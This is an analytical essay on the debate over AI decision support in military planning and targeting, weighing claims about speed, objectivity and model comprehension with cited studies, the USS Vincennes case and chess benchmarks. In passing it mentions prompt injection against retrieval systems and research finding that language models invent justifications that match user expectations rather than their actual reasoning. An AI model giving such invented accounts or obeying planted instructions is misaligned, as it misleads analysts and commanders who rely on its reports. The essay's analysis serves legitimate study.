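# Speed, Objectivity and Understanding: The Dispute over AI Support for Military Decisions

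## What AI decision support is and what the dispute is about

A military decision support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person keeps formal authority to decide. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Early versions ran on hand-built decision trees. Current ones learn patterns from large bodies of data, and some contain a large language model ("language model" for short), a neural network that developers train to predict text and then adjust to follow instructions. Staff use these systems to sort intelligence, find targets and draft plans. Weapons that select and attack targets on their own are a separate category with their own rules, which in the United States are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems*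 that the directive does not cover software that recommends targets or gives a commander ranked options.

In July 2024, Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, outlined the dispute over these systems in *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency*, an essay for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. Supporters, he wrote, might argue that the speed and objectivity of AI could improve decisions under pressure. They might also propose human oversight and fine-tuning on military data as safeguards. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which changes its internal weights. Lamparth rejected these arguments. He wrote that speed without comprehension risks dangerous misreadings of complex situations, and that training on classified data leaves vulnerabilities and possible biases in place. He also doubted that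 human oversight would be reliable, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

His main fear was escalation, a step that raises the level of violence or threat in a conflict. He called for a treaty to postpone the use of language models in military decision-making until developers can give behavioural guarantees or states agree on just causes for deployment. A behavioural guarantee is an assurance that a system will keep to a rule for every possible input, not only those tested.

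Lamparth names no supporters of the position, but it does have them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of November 2023 promised leaders "better decisions faster", as quoted in Foreign Affairs' *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the promise as software that handles more information than a commander can, and faster, without needing sleep or giving way to stress. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want wider adoption, but they list many of the same risks as Lamparth, including automation bias. They disagree with him about the remedy. They would keep language models in narrow roles, certify operators and continue testing, whereas Lamparth treats a guarantee as the bare minimum.

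The dispute comes down to four claims that evidence can test:

1. Faster is better. Tempo is the rate at which a force decides and acts, compared with its opponent. The claim is that a higher tempo improves results, not merely that it shortens the work.
2. Machines are more objective. Objectivity has three senses here: freedom from emotion, consistency across like cases, and absence of systematic bias. Software that feels no fear can still treat like cases differently, or err in the same direction every time.
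3. A lack of comprehension undoes both advantages. Comprehension is a grasp of what a situation means, and correct handling of cases unlike those in the training data is the test of it.
4. Training on classified data repairs the lack. This holds only if models misjudge military situations because they have had too little military material, and not because of how they learn.

Human oversight bears on all four, since an error does less harm if somebody catches it in time.

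### The decision loop, planning and targeting

Much of the case for speed rests on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of combat decision-making. A commander collects reports, works out what they mean, chooses and acts, and the action changes what there is to observe. The side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Wood and colleagues place decision support in the first three steps, where software sifts intelligence, builds a picture of the situation, and then generates and ranks options. The objection about comprehension is mainly about the orient step, where a faster loop means that a misreading leads to action sooner.

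The options, called courses of action, are candidate plans that staff present to a commander. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into four parts. Mission analysis establishes the objective, the constraints and the resources. Staff then develop several courses of action and test them through wargames and risk assessments, and the commander decides. Planning depends heavily on predicting the enemy's own course of action, and Park and colleagues warn that plans built on a wrong prediction may fail.

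Planning overlaps with the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to checking, approving, striking and assessing it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the American process up to the strike, following the journalist Shashank Joshi. After a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the units. Software speeds up some of these steps more than others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that commanders who see the data move in seconds will underestimate how much time and how many people the judgement calls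 still need.

### Three kinds of system

Wood and colleagues chose their title because "AI" covers systems with little in common, and they ask anyone who makes a claim about AI to name the system they mean. Face recognition raises the problem of ethnic bias. Software that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech hardly raises that problem in the same form, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspect. A finding about one is therefore weak evidence about the other. Three kinds of system matter most in the dispute over military decisions.

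An image classifier attaches labels such as "tank", "truck" or "radar" to what a sensor picks up. Its typical weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the situations in which it is used. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on winter or European scenes and then used to find tanks in a desert. Such a system can report a wrong label with high confidence, so users can't rely on its confidence score to detect errors.

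An optimiser searches possible assignments for the one that scores best on a stated measure. It could be used in the US air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that produces a day's air missions. Matching weapons to targets and then allocating aircraft, crews and tankers takes about 30 of those hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the allocation to parcel delivery, where companies already solve similar scheduling problems, and expect software to produce a schedule in minutes. They doubt that software can reliably choose the weapon for each target and think this still takes experienced people. Defense One, however, lists matching munitions to targets among the core functions of a system already in service. An optimiser of this sort does not make up facts, but if a building is on the target list by mistake, it will schedule a strike on it as it would for any other target.

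A language model produces text and is trained to predict the next word from the words before it. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) notes that most military uses go beyond that task. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several American programmes. One is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the company Scale AI fine-tuned to generate courses of action and analyse adversaries. Another is Thunderforge, a 2025 project for wargaming and theatre-level planning. The characteristic failure of language models is hallucination, a fluent statement that is false. Lamparth's example of a chatbot that can name the standard chess openings and still propose an illegal move applies to language models but not to an optimiser with the rules of the game written into it. His wider complaint, that learning from examples never yields certainty,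 also applies to image classifiers.

Real products combine the three. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, has computer vision, planning and generative AI as separate functions, according to company documentation cited in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Defense One describes the system's language model as an interface to the other parts, not a source of target recommendations. When such a product gives bad advice, it takes some work to find out which part caused the error.

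### One request, step by step

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes a language-model system for image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves documents and gives them to the model to read, without changing the model's weights. For example, an analyst with a reconnaissance photograph might want to know how the manual describes the type of radar it seems to show.

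Errors can enter before the analyst types anything. NDTV, citing Wired magazine, described a Palantir demonstration in which software flags unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery and the analyst then asks a chatbot about it. If the software flags something wrongly, the conversation starts from a false premise.

The manuals are another source of error. In the Brazilian system, software has already split them into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and turned the diagrams into text, partly by having a small vision model write captions. Another model converts each piece into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and a database stores the result with its title and page number. Any bad captions or outdated pages become part of the reference material.

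The system converts the analyst's question in the same way and fetches the 20 closest passages. A slower model then compares each passage with the question token by token, and the system keeps at most five. If the relevant passage is not among them, the language model answers without it, and the answer may not show that anything is missing.

The system then assembles the text that the language model will process. This contains standing instructions to cite sources, up to 15 rules drawn from users' complaints, the surviving passages, up to 100 earlier turns of the conversation, and the question. During testing, a reviewer asked for target descriptions in numbered lists, and the system applied that rule to later queries. That was harmless, but the system could also apply a mistaken correction about radar types to later queries. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* warns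 of another danger, prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model processes.

Next the model writes its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. It can make mistakes at this stage even when it has the right passage. Dantas and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.1, ten multiple-choice questions on the manual. It got five right when it had to justify its answers and seven when it gave only a letter. They suspect that an early mistake in the justification leads to a wrong final choice, but ten questions is a very small sample, and the team also allowed different amounts of randomness in the two runs.

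Finally, the analyst reads the answer, may or may not check it against the cited pages, and writes a report. Someone may then condense that report for a commander, perhaps with another language model. The summary is several steps removed from the photograph and may leave out a doubt that the analyst recorded.

The Brazilian team also ran a pilot in which four analysts answered the same ten questions using only the manual. Three scored ten and one scored eight, in 26.5 minutes on average. The system scored eight in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. It took 20.3 minutes when it also gave the justifications that make an answer checkable, so about two thirds of the time saved came from leaving them out. The test ran on a laptop, and better hardware would shorten both of the system's times. None of the analysts used the system. Dantas and colleagues call the work a feasibility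 pilot and leave the comparison of analysts with and without the system for later.

They chose retrieval because it ties answers to real documents, which makes hallucination less likely and lets an analyst look up the page behind an answer. The model can also use a new edition of a manual as soon as someone uploads it. The rules drawn from users' complaints adjust the model's behaviour further, without the expense of fine-tuning. Defense Llama, by contrast, is fine-tuned. "Giving the model classified data" can mean either retrieval or fine-tuning, and evidence about one method does not settle questions about the other.

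### What the evidence can show

Secrecy limits what the public can learn about military AI decision support. Park and colleagues report that public technical details and empirical evaluations of complete planning systems remain scarce, and Wood and colleagues had to infer the likely uses of some systems from known military needs.

In simulations where language models make the decisions, researchers can change one detail at a time and repeat the run as often as they like. These simulations show what a model tends to do in a given scenario, but not how its output would affect a commander who received it as advice. Experiments with human participants can show that, particularly when researchers randomly assign who gets the advice, but these experiments lack the stakes of a real war. Records of real operations reflect those stakes but lack a comparison group, since outsiders seldom know what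 the same staff would have done without the software. CSET has urged military units to share performance metrics with specialists and to document system flaws and user mistakes. If armed forces published such records, researchers could use them to estimate error rates. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is useful for testing the claim about classified data, though the available comparisons come from public research rather than classified work.

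No number of passed tests can guarantee how an AI system will behave, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and a single failure is enough to disprove such a guarantee. Lamparth expects errors to become rarer as models improve but never to reach zero. Findings from 2024 about how often systems fail might therefore no longer hold for better models, but this part of his argument still would. A guarantee may not be the right standard, however, since human staffs cannot offer one either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

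## The case that speed and objectivity improve decisions

Supporters of AI decision support start from the fact that people made the mistakes in Belgrade and Kunduz. If tired, frightened and overloaded staff already make bad decisions, software doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement.

The American government has made this view its policy. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the degree to which a system does what its users intend. Under the strategy, dated 9 January, officials have 30 days from a model's public release to get it to the forces. A new board can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring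 that no statute requires. One of seven flagship projects will develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" ("kill chain" is a common military name for the targeting cycle).

President Trump gave the intelligence agencies the same direction on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He argues that AI can protect American forces and enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and that competitors already use it with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", a demanding standard for software prone to distribution shift. Kane and Chaudhry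 (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum names no office to provide this assurance and directs no money to it. They are right about the money, but the memorandum does give named defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods of testing.

Much of this policy concerns how fast the armed forces acquire software, which is separate from how fast a commander should decide. A headquarters with the newest model could use it to spend longer on each decision. Hegseth conflates the two when he tells officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Even if the United States is in a race to adopt AI, the case for quicker decisions must rest on what happens inside a headquarters.

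### Why staffs want to work faster

The most ordinary reason for using AI support is that staff have too much to read. Benjamin Jensen, a professor at Marine Corps University and an Army reserve officer, argues in *AI is about to reshape command structures* (Defense One, 2025) that headquarters have kept adding people to handle more information, and that each addition now brings less benefit and requires more coordination. According to CSET, the pressure is clearest at the operational level of war, between single battles and overall strategy, where commanders must combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions.

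Supporters hope AI will improve planning decisions as well as speed them up, because a commander who sees more options may find a better one. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), a paper by an Italian Army major for Marine Corps University Press, examines COA-GPT, an experimental US Army system. Staff give a language model the mission, military doctrine and images of the terrain. The model proposes a course of action, the commander comments on it, and the model revises it. Once the commander approves a plan, the system runs it in a simulation and scores the result. According to Gallitelli, a human staff needs hours or days for this stage and usually has time for two or three options, whereas COA-GPT can produce a valid one in seconds and can generate dozens. This benefit depends on the options being different in substance and on somebody having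 time to compare them.

Jensen has a similar hope for the hours that staff now spend on briefing slides and routine estimates. He expects staff to use them for "what if" questions, such as what happens if the enemy moves first or a key assumption is wrong. He also warns that many untrained users treat a model as a substitute for critical thinking.

Crews defending against missiles have no such choice about how to spend the time. If a ship detects a missile 60 kilometres away travelling at a kilometre a second, the crew has one minute to identify it, decide and respond. Talbert (2026), an Army reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, accepts in *The Triage Trap* that machines may have to act faster than people in such cases. His essay is mostly a warning about speed, but he writes that in a war between equals "slow can be dead". Gallitelli would let software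 act against missiles within set limits while a person watches and can veto it. This is close to the limit of what counts as decision support, because a veto is of little use if it takes longer than the missile's flight.

Command posts also need speed to survive. A large headquarters gives off radio signals, takes time to move and makes a good target for artillery, missiles and drones. Jensen points to the Russian headquarters that Ukrainian forces destroyed at a site now known as the "Graveyard of Command Posts". The essay in Military Strategy Magazine on AI-enabled staffs treats spreading a command post over several sites as a tactical necessity. If software does part of the staff work, fewer people have to be in one place and they can move more often. This argument holds even if the decisions are no better than before, because the staff must survive to make decisions at all.

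Supporters also argue that opponents will automate regardless of what the United States does. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, describe a Chinese doctrine of paralysing American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range attacks. They conclude that staffs that can't disperse and re-form may not survive the opening salvo. *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, a 2025 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that extreme scepticism could give an advantage to "less scrupulous competitors", but it also criticises companies for marketing language models as immediate replacements for intelligence analysts. Competition is a good reason to study the technology and prepare for an enemy who uses it, but a weaker reason to match the enemy's pace, because the enemy's fast decisions may be bad ones.

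The CSIS report comes closest to offering evidence that faster staffs do better. It lists "tempo beats mass" among its findings and says that small staffs working with AI agents consistently produced more viable options than larger traditional staffs, and did so faster. But its main recommendation rests on a less direct test. Jensen and Strohmeyer held three workshops with experienced officers and used language models to develop three designs for a new staff. They then had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluate the designs against a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. All three models rated the same design best, but their agreement is weak evidence of how well a staff built around language models would perform. The Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, which sells such systems to the military. Jensen and Strohmeyer do call for a long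 campaign of experiments comparing competing staff designs.

### Three arguments about objectivity

Supporters also claim that software is more objective than people, and they need a separate argument for each of the three senses of "objective".

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument about emotion in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers. He reasoned that because a robot has no life to protect, its designers can make it hold fire and risk damage until it is sure of a target. A robot also feels no fear or anger, and it need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore or distort facts that contradict what they expect to see. Arkin drew on a US military survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted to hitting civilians or damaging property without need. The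 angrier troops were more likely to have done so. Arkin argued that robots might come to behave better than soldiers do, though he never claimed they would be perfect.

Arkin was writing about robots that fire weapons, and his argument is weaker when applied to software that gives advice. The commander who reads the advice may still be afraid, and a ship's captain still has something to lose, so can't wait calmly for certainty. Arkin's point about scenario fulfilment does still apply, since a system that keeps reporting what the sensors measure could help a frightened crew notice that it has misread the situation. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), objected more broadly that emotion includes compassion, which sometimes stops people from killing.

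Another argument for AI support is that it could make decisions more consistent, since experts often disagree. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases independently. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by more than half, while the company's executives had expected a difference of about a tenth. If targeting officers vary as much, whether a building is struck may depend on who is on duty. Gallitelli expects doctrine in COA-GPT's instructions to make the quality of plans more even across staffs with different backgrounds, including when they are short of time and under stress. Language models fit this argument poorly, though, because they can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, as researchers have measured in simulations.

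Consistency is useful, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. For a numerical estimate, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures scatter. Suppose staff officers estimate how many people are inside a building. Their estimates are one person too low on average, with a standard deviation of three, so the average squared error is 1 + 9 = 10. A program that is always exactly two people too low has no scatter, so its error is 4, lower than a single officer's. But if nine officers estimate independently and average their answers, the variance falls from 9 to 1 and the total error falls to 2, lower than the program's. Running the program nine times would not reduce its error. Real officers share briefings and assumptions, so their errors are less independent than in this example. Several headquarters that all use one program will also share its errors,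 so their estimates will agree but all be wrong in the same direction.

Supporters can argue that systematic bias is easier to examine in software than in an officer. Engineers can run the software on a thousand old cases, find the direction of its errors and correct them. Hegseth's strategy goes partway towards this by ordering benchmarks for "model objectivity" and making them a main criterion for buying AI. But his concern is ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and Trump's memorandum likewise rules out ideological bias. A model could pass a test for political slant and still consistently overestimate enemy strength. Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024), in *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them*, favour military use of language models but deny that an unbiased one is possible, since fallible people produce the training data. They think developers can at most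 aim for a level of bias acceptable for a particular use.

COA-GPT shows how a seemingly neutral calculation can introduce bias. According to Gallitelli, its simulation adds ten points when a plan destroys enemy forces or takes key terrain, and subtracts ten when friendly units are lost or retreat. It also counts casualties on both sides. The scoring is consistent and free of anger, but it leaves out civilian deaths and how the population will react afterwards. A plan that flattens a village can therefore score as well as one that goes around it. Gallitelli compares this to the Vietnam War under US defence secretary Robert McNamara, when the military measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated their counts to please their superiors, and only 2 per cent of American commanders later called the body count an effective measure. He worries that such scores give commanders a "false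 illusion of objectivity" and lead them to discount anything that isn't measured.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles against them. The computer had the right information, but the crew did not use it.

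Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. An operator wrongly linked it to a military transponder signal, and part of the crew became convinced that it was an F-14 fighter. Crew members then told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending towards the ship, but the recorded Aegis data showed it climbing. Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data, which he called "scenario fulfilment", might have played a major part. The first public account repeated the mistake about the plane's descent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information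 on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described the plane as diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, whereas Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing.

This case gives supporters of automation a strong argument, and Arkin used it. The sensors worked and fear could not affect them, while the people under attack saw what they expected to see. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his ship's system.

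Critics counter that the correct output saved nobody. Operators misread it, officers repeated the error aloud, and the captain acted on what he heard. Aegis also measured the aircraft's height and speed but did not establish its identity or purpose, so the crew still had to judge what it was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to respond by modifying the displays that show critical information about approaching targets and giving Aegis operators psychological tests.

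During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence crews made the opposite mistake to the Vincennes crew. Talbert recalls that they trusted automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Telling crews to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm in Iraq. The Vincennes case best supports modest decision aids, such as a display that plainly shows an aircraft is climbing when someone has just said it is descending. It offers little support for faster decisions, because the crew was already deciding too fast to notice the contradiction.

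### How long a decision should take

A simple rule makes the trade-off between haste and care more exact. Let t be the time spent checking, c the cost of each minute of delay, p(t) the chance that the decision is still wrong after t minutes, and L the loss if it is wrong. The best t is the one that minimises

c·t + p(t)·L.

The first term grows as the commander waits, and the second shrinks as checking removes errors. The commander should keep checking as long as another minute reduces the expected loss from errors by more than c, and stop when −p′(t)·L = c.

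Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decision has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong without any checking, and that each minute of checking removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so that p(t) = 0.2·e^(−0.1t). A wrong decision loses 1,000 points and each minute of delay loses 2. The best checking time is then about 23 minutes, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of error and an expected loss of 66 points. A commander who checks for only 3 minutes loses 40 fewer points to delay, but the chance of error is 15 per cent and the expected loss rises to about 154 points. If a missile is on its way and each minute of delay loses 100 points, the commander should act at once, because even the first minute of checking can't save more than 20 points.

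Suppose that staff need 40 minutes to gather information before they can check anything, and software cuts this to 10. If every minute of delay does equal harm, the best checking time is still 23 minutes, so all 30 minutes saved go towards a faster decision, which comes after 33 minutes instead of 63. But suppose there is a deadline 50 minutes after the first report, perhaps because an aircraft will run out of fuel. Without the software, staff have only 10 minutes left for checking and a 7.4 per cent chance of error. With it, they can check for the full 23 minutes, which cuts the chance of error to 2 per cent, and still finish 17 minutes early. In that case the time saved allows a more careful decision, as Jensen hopes it will.

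The rule assumes that checking catches errors. On the Vincennes, another minute with the same people repeating the same report might have changed nothing. The rule also puts delay and error on one scale, although they often harm different people. A commander's own troops may suffer from delay, and civilians from a wrong target. Commanders have to judge c and L because no instrument measures them. Institutions influence those judgments, and Talbert worries that speed will easily take priority "when every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation". Hegseth's strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed and cycle time for its flagship projects. It also calls for measures of use and mission impact, but not a count of the errors that reviewers catch.

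### More targets for the same reviewers

Time saved on each target doesn't help reviewers if the number of targets grows faster. In another invented example, twenty reviewers each work 12 hours, or 14,400 minutes in total. They have 14.4 minutes for each target if software gives them 1,000, and about 2.9 minutes if it gives them 5,000. Kane and Chaudhry cite totals of this size, with reports of about 1,000 targets in the first day of the American campaign against Iran in 2026 and a later claim of 5,000 in one day.

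Suppose 1 per cent of the records are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have 14.4 minutes and 40 per cent when they have 2.9 minutes.

| | 1,000 targets | 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per target | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Wrong records | 10 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 30 |

Five times as many targets lead to fifteen times as many mistakes. If the reviewers had still caught 80 per cent of the wrong targets, 10 would have passed, so the other 20 result from hurried review. The army could restore the original 14.4 minutes by assigning 100 reviewers instead of 20, but it would then lose much of the staff saving that made the software attractive.

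Supporters could reply that better software would also make the list more accurate. It might, but in the example, the share of wrong records would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.07 per cent to let only 2 wrong targets through at the faster pace. Software could also sort the list so that reviewers spend their time on doubtful cases. This works if the software can identify those cases, but a classifier that gives wrong records high confidence scores will send its worst errors to the reviewers' shortest checks.

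More review time wouldn't solve Talbert's "triage trap", in which some options never reach a person. If the system shows one building and filters out the alternatives, a reviewer can spend 15 minutes on that building without learning that the heat signature had another possible explanation. Talbert wants doctrine to require competing hypotheses and explicit uncertainty for irreversible decisions. He would also hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and have the person authorising a strike explain in one sentence why the target qualifies now.

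### Whether tempo decides wars

The case for speed is based on Boyd's idea that the side with the faster decision loop wins. Gallitelli accepts much of this. He calls the relative speed and effectiveness of decisions the most critical capabilities in military operations, and extends an old naval rule about striking effectively first to every kind of warfare. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, predicts that differences in decision-making capability, including speed, will be decisive.

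Other strategists doubt this. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that by making prediction easier, AI raises the value of the good data and clear judgement about goals that prediction depends on. Both are scarce in war, and an enemy will attack them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect organisations that adopt AI to become more complex, and wars to bring uncertainty and friction instead of quick robotic victories. This is at odds with Jensen and Strohmeyer's vision of a small, fast staff. If they are right, some of the people whom software removes from the planning cell will come back to manage data and settle disputes about what the output means.

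An opponent may also choose to mislead a fast system rather than try to outrun it. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where decoy artillery and misleading movements drew the other side's strikes away from real equipment. The deceived force reportedly lost about half its strength. Public details are few, and results from an exercise may not carry over to war. Still, a force that finds and strikes targets faster will also strike decoys faster, and it may run out of munitions sooner.

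Gallitelli himself gives a reason not to rely on tempo. He cites the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who stressed that the enemy reacts, that information in war is often wrong, and that courage and the will to fight matter as well as numbers. Gallitelli thinks the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan showed how an army can win engagements by its own measures without reaching the political result it wanted. A faster decision loop would not have revealed that the army was measuring the wrong thing. Kane and Chaudhry raise a more practical doubt. They think a military's ability to use a technology widely matters more in competition than early access to it. They also note that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its flagship AI projects.

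Supporters argue that delay also kills people. In May 1987, the year before the Vincennes incident, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not defend the ship in time, and 37 sailors died. Rogers and his crew knew about the Stark when they saw an unidentified aircraft coming towards them. Counting only the victims of hasty decisions leaves out those sailors, as well as soldiers under shelling who wait for someone to approve a strike on the guns. Talbert accepts this argument for missile defence and drone swarms, where he would relax some safeguards, but rejects it for deliberate and strategic strikes, where he considers bypassing judgement far more dangerous than delay. The argument is therefore stronger for a missile in flight, which leaves no time for a second opinion, than for a building that has been on a target list for months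 and will usually still be there after another quarter of an hour of checking.

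## The objection that AI does not understand what it analyses

Another fifteen minutes of checking helps only if the person or program doing it can tell when something is wrong. Critics say that AI often can't, because it doesn't understand what it analyses. They use this objection to make three different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The objection takes three forms. The first is that a language model can use a subject's vocabulary without grasping its ideas. The second is that people in war have to reason from few, misleading and unfamiliar facts, and that systems that learn from examples cannot do this. The third is that no current method can guarantee that a model will follow a rule for every possible input.

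Lamparth treats the lack of guarantees as a consequence of the lack of concepts, but either can occur without the other. A veteran intelligence officer can't promise never to make a mistake, even though she understands her subject, and a pocket calculator comes close to a guarantee without understanding anything.

### Chess as a test of concepts

In his Carnegie Council essay, Lamparth illustrates a model that has not internalised concepts with a chatbot that names chess openings and then proposes illegal moves. Chess suits the argument because its rules are short and widely explained. A person who can describe how a bishop moves but then slides one along a row has learned to state the rule without learning to apply it.

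Results from many models tested in 2025 supported his view. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) tested models in 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On each turn a model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. On average, ordinary language models lost 72 per cent of their games by failing to give a valid instruction, and won fewer than 1 per cent. "Reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, lost 24 per cent this way and won 45 per cent. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 games.

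Against a chess engine, o3 at its low setting reached an Elo rating of about 758, slightly above the average on the website chess.com. By April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the same benchmark at 1,511, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. A player with that rating should score nearly 99 per cent of the points against one rated 758.

Some of the failures had little to do with chess. *ChessArena* (2025) counts illegal moves separately from answers whose format the testing program couldn't read. In one mode, 51 per cent of o3's answers were unreadable and only 1.6 per cent were illegal. The list of legal moves made a bigger difference to a small model that the researchers had trained on chess. It made illegal moves 0.2 per cent of the time with the list and 31 per cent without it, so it had learned to choose between moves better than it had learned which moves were legal.

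*ChessBench* (2026) describes a similar gap. Claude Opus made legal moves 8 per cent of the time without a list of legal moves and 73 per cent of the time with one. Claude itself wrote the summary that gives these figures, which is a reason for caution. The summary attributes the illegal moves to a failure to keep track of the board, but a model that only has to copy a move from a list and still fails a quarter of the time must have some other problem as well.

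The newest models can manage without the list. On an independent leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra made legal moves 99.5 per cent of the time over 61 games and played at roughly the level of a club player. Claude Fable 5.2 made legal moves 98.2 per cent of the time, though over only 11 games. Chessbenchllm gives each model the position and the earlier moves, allows one retry after an illegal move, and counts a second illegal move as a loss. If errors are independent, a model with a 99.5 per cent success rate still has about an 18 per cent chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game, whereas competent human players almost never make one.

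Lamparth predicted errors that shrink towards zero without reaching it, and so far he is right. But a program that makes one illegal move in 200 and plays at club level has learned much more than the names of the openings. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* goes further, saying that the written reasoning of its Gemini 3 models draws on concepts such as king safety and pawn structure. Written reasoning is weak evidence, however. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that language models can make up justifications that match what the user expects rather than how they reached their answers.

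Unfamiliar positions are a better test, since a model can't have memorised the answer. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 100 newly generated positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent. Five experienced human players, who each tried about 20 of the puzzles, scored between 40 and 75 per cent. The best model was a little behind the weakest player, which would be a poor result for a chess engine but is surprisingly good for a system that had only learned sentences about chess.

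### Reasoning from few and misleading facts

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that war requires abductive reasoning, whereas machines learn by induction. War differs in this from chess, where every piece is visible and none is a decoy.

Induction is reasoning from many cases to a general pattern. If the last fifty supply convoys took the northern road, the next one probably will too. Abduction is reasoning from a surprising fact to the explanation that would best account for it. If the northern road is empty tonight, the enemy may have noticed the drone watching it, run out of fuel or begun a retreat, and the pattern of the fifty earlier convoys isn't enough to tell which.

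Hunter and Bowen, both specialists in international relations, say that machine learning relies on induction, that command decisions need abduction, and that neither can replace the other. If they are right, more data and computing power will not make AI good at command, either in a single battle or in overall strategy. Their description of the job has support among practitioners. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, argues for abductive reasoning in intelligence work.

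The weak point of this objection is the inference from how a system learns to what it can do. A language model learns from examples, but many of those examples are texts in which doctors, detectives and historians reason from a clue to an explanation. Only tests can show whether a model has learned to reason this way.

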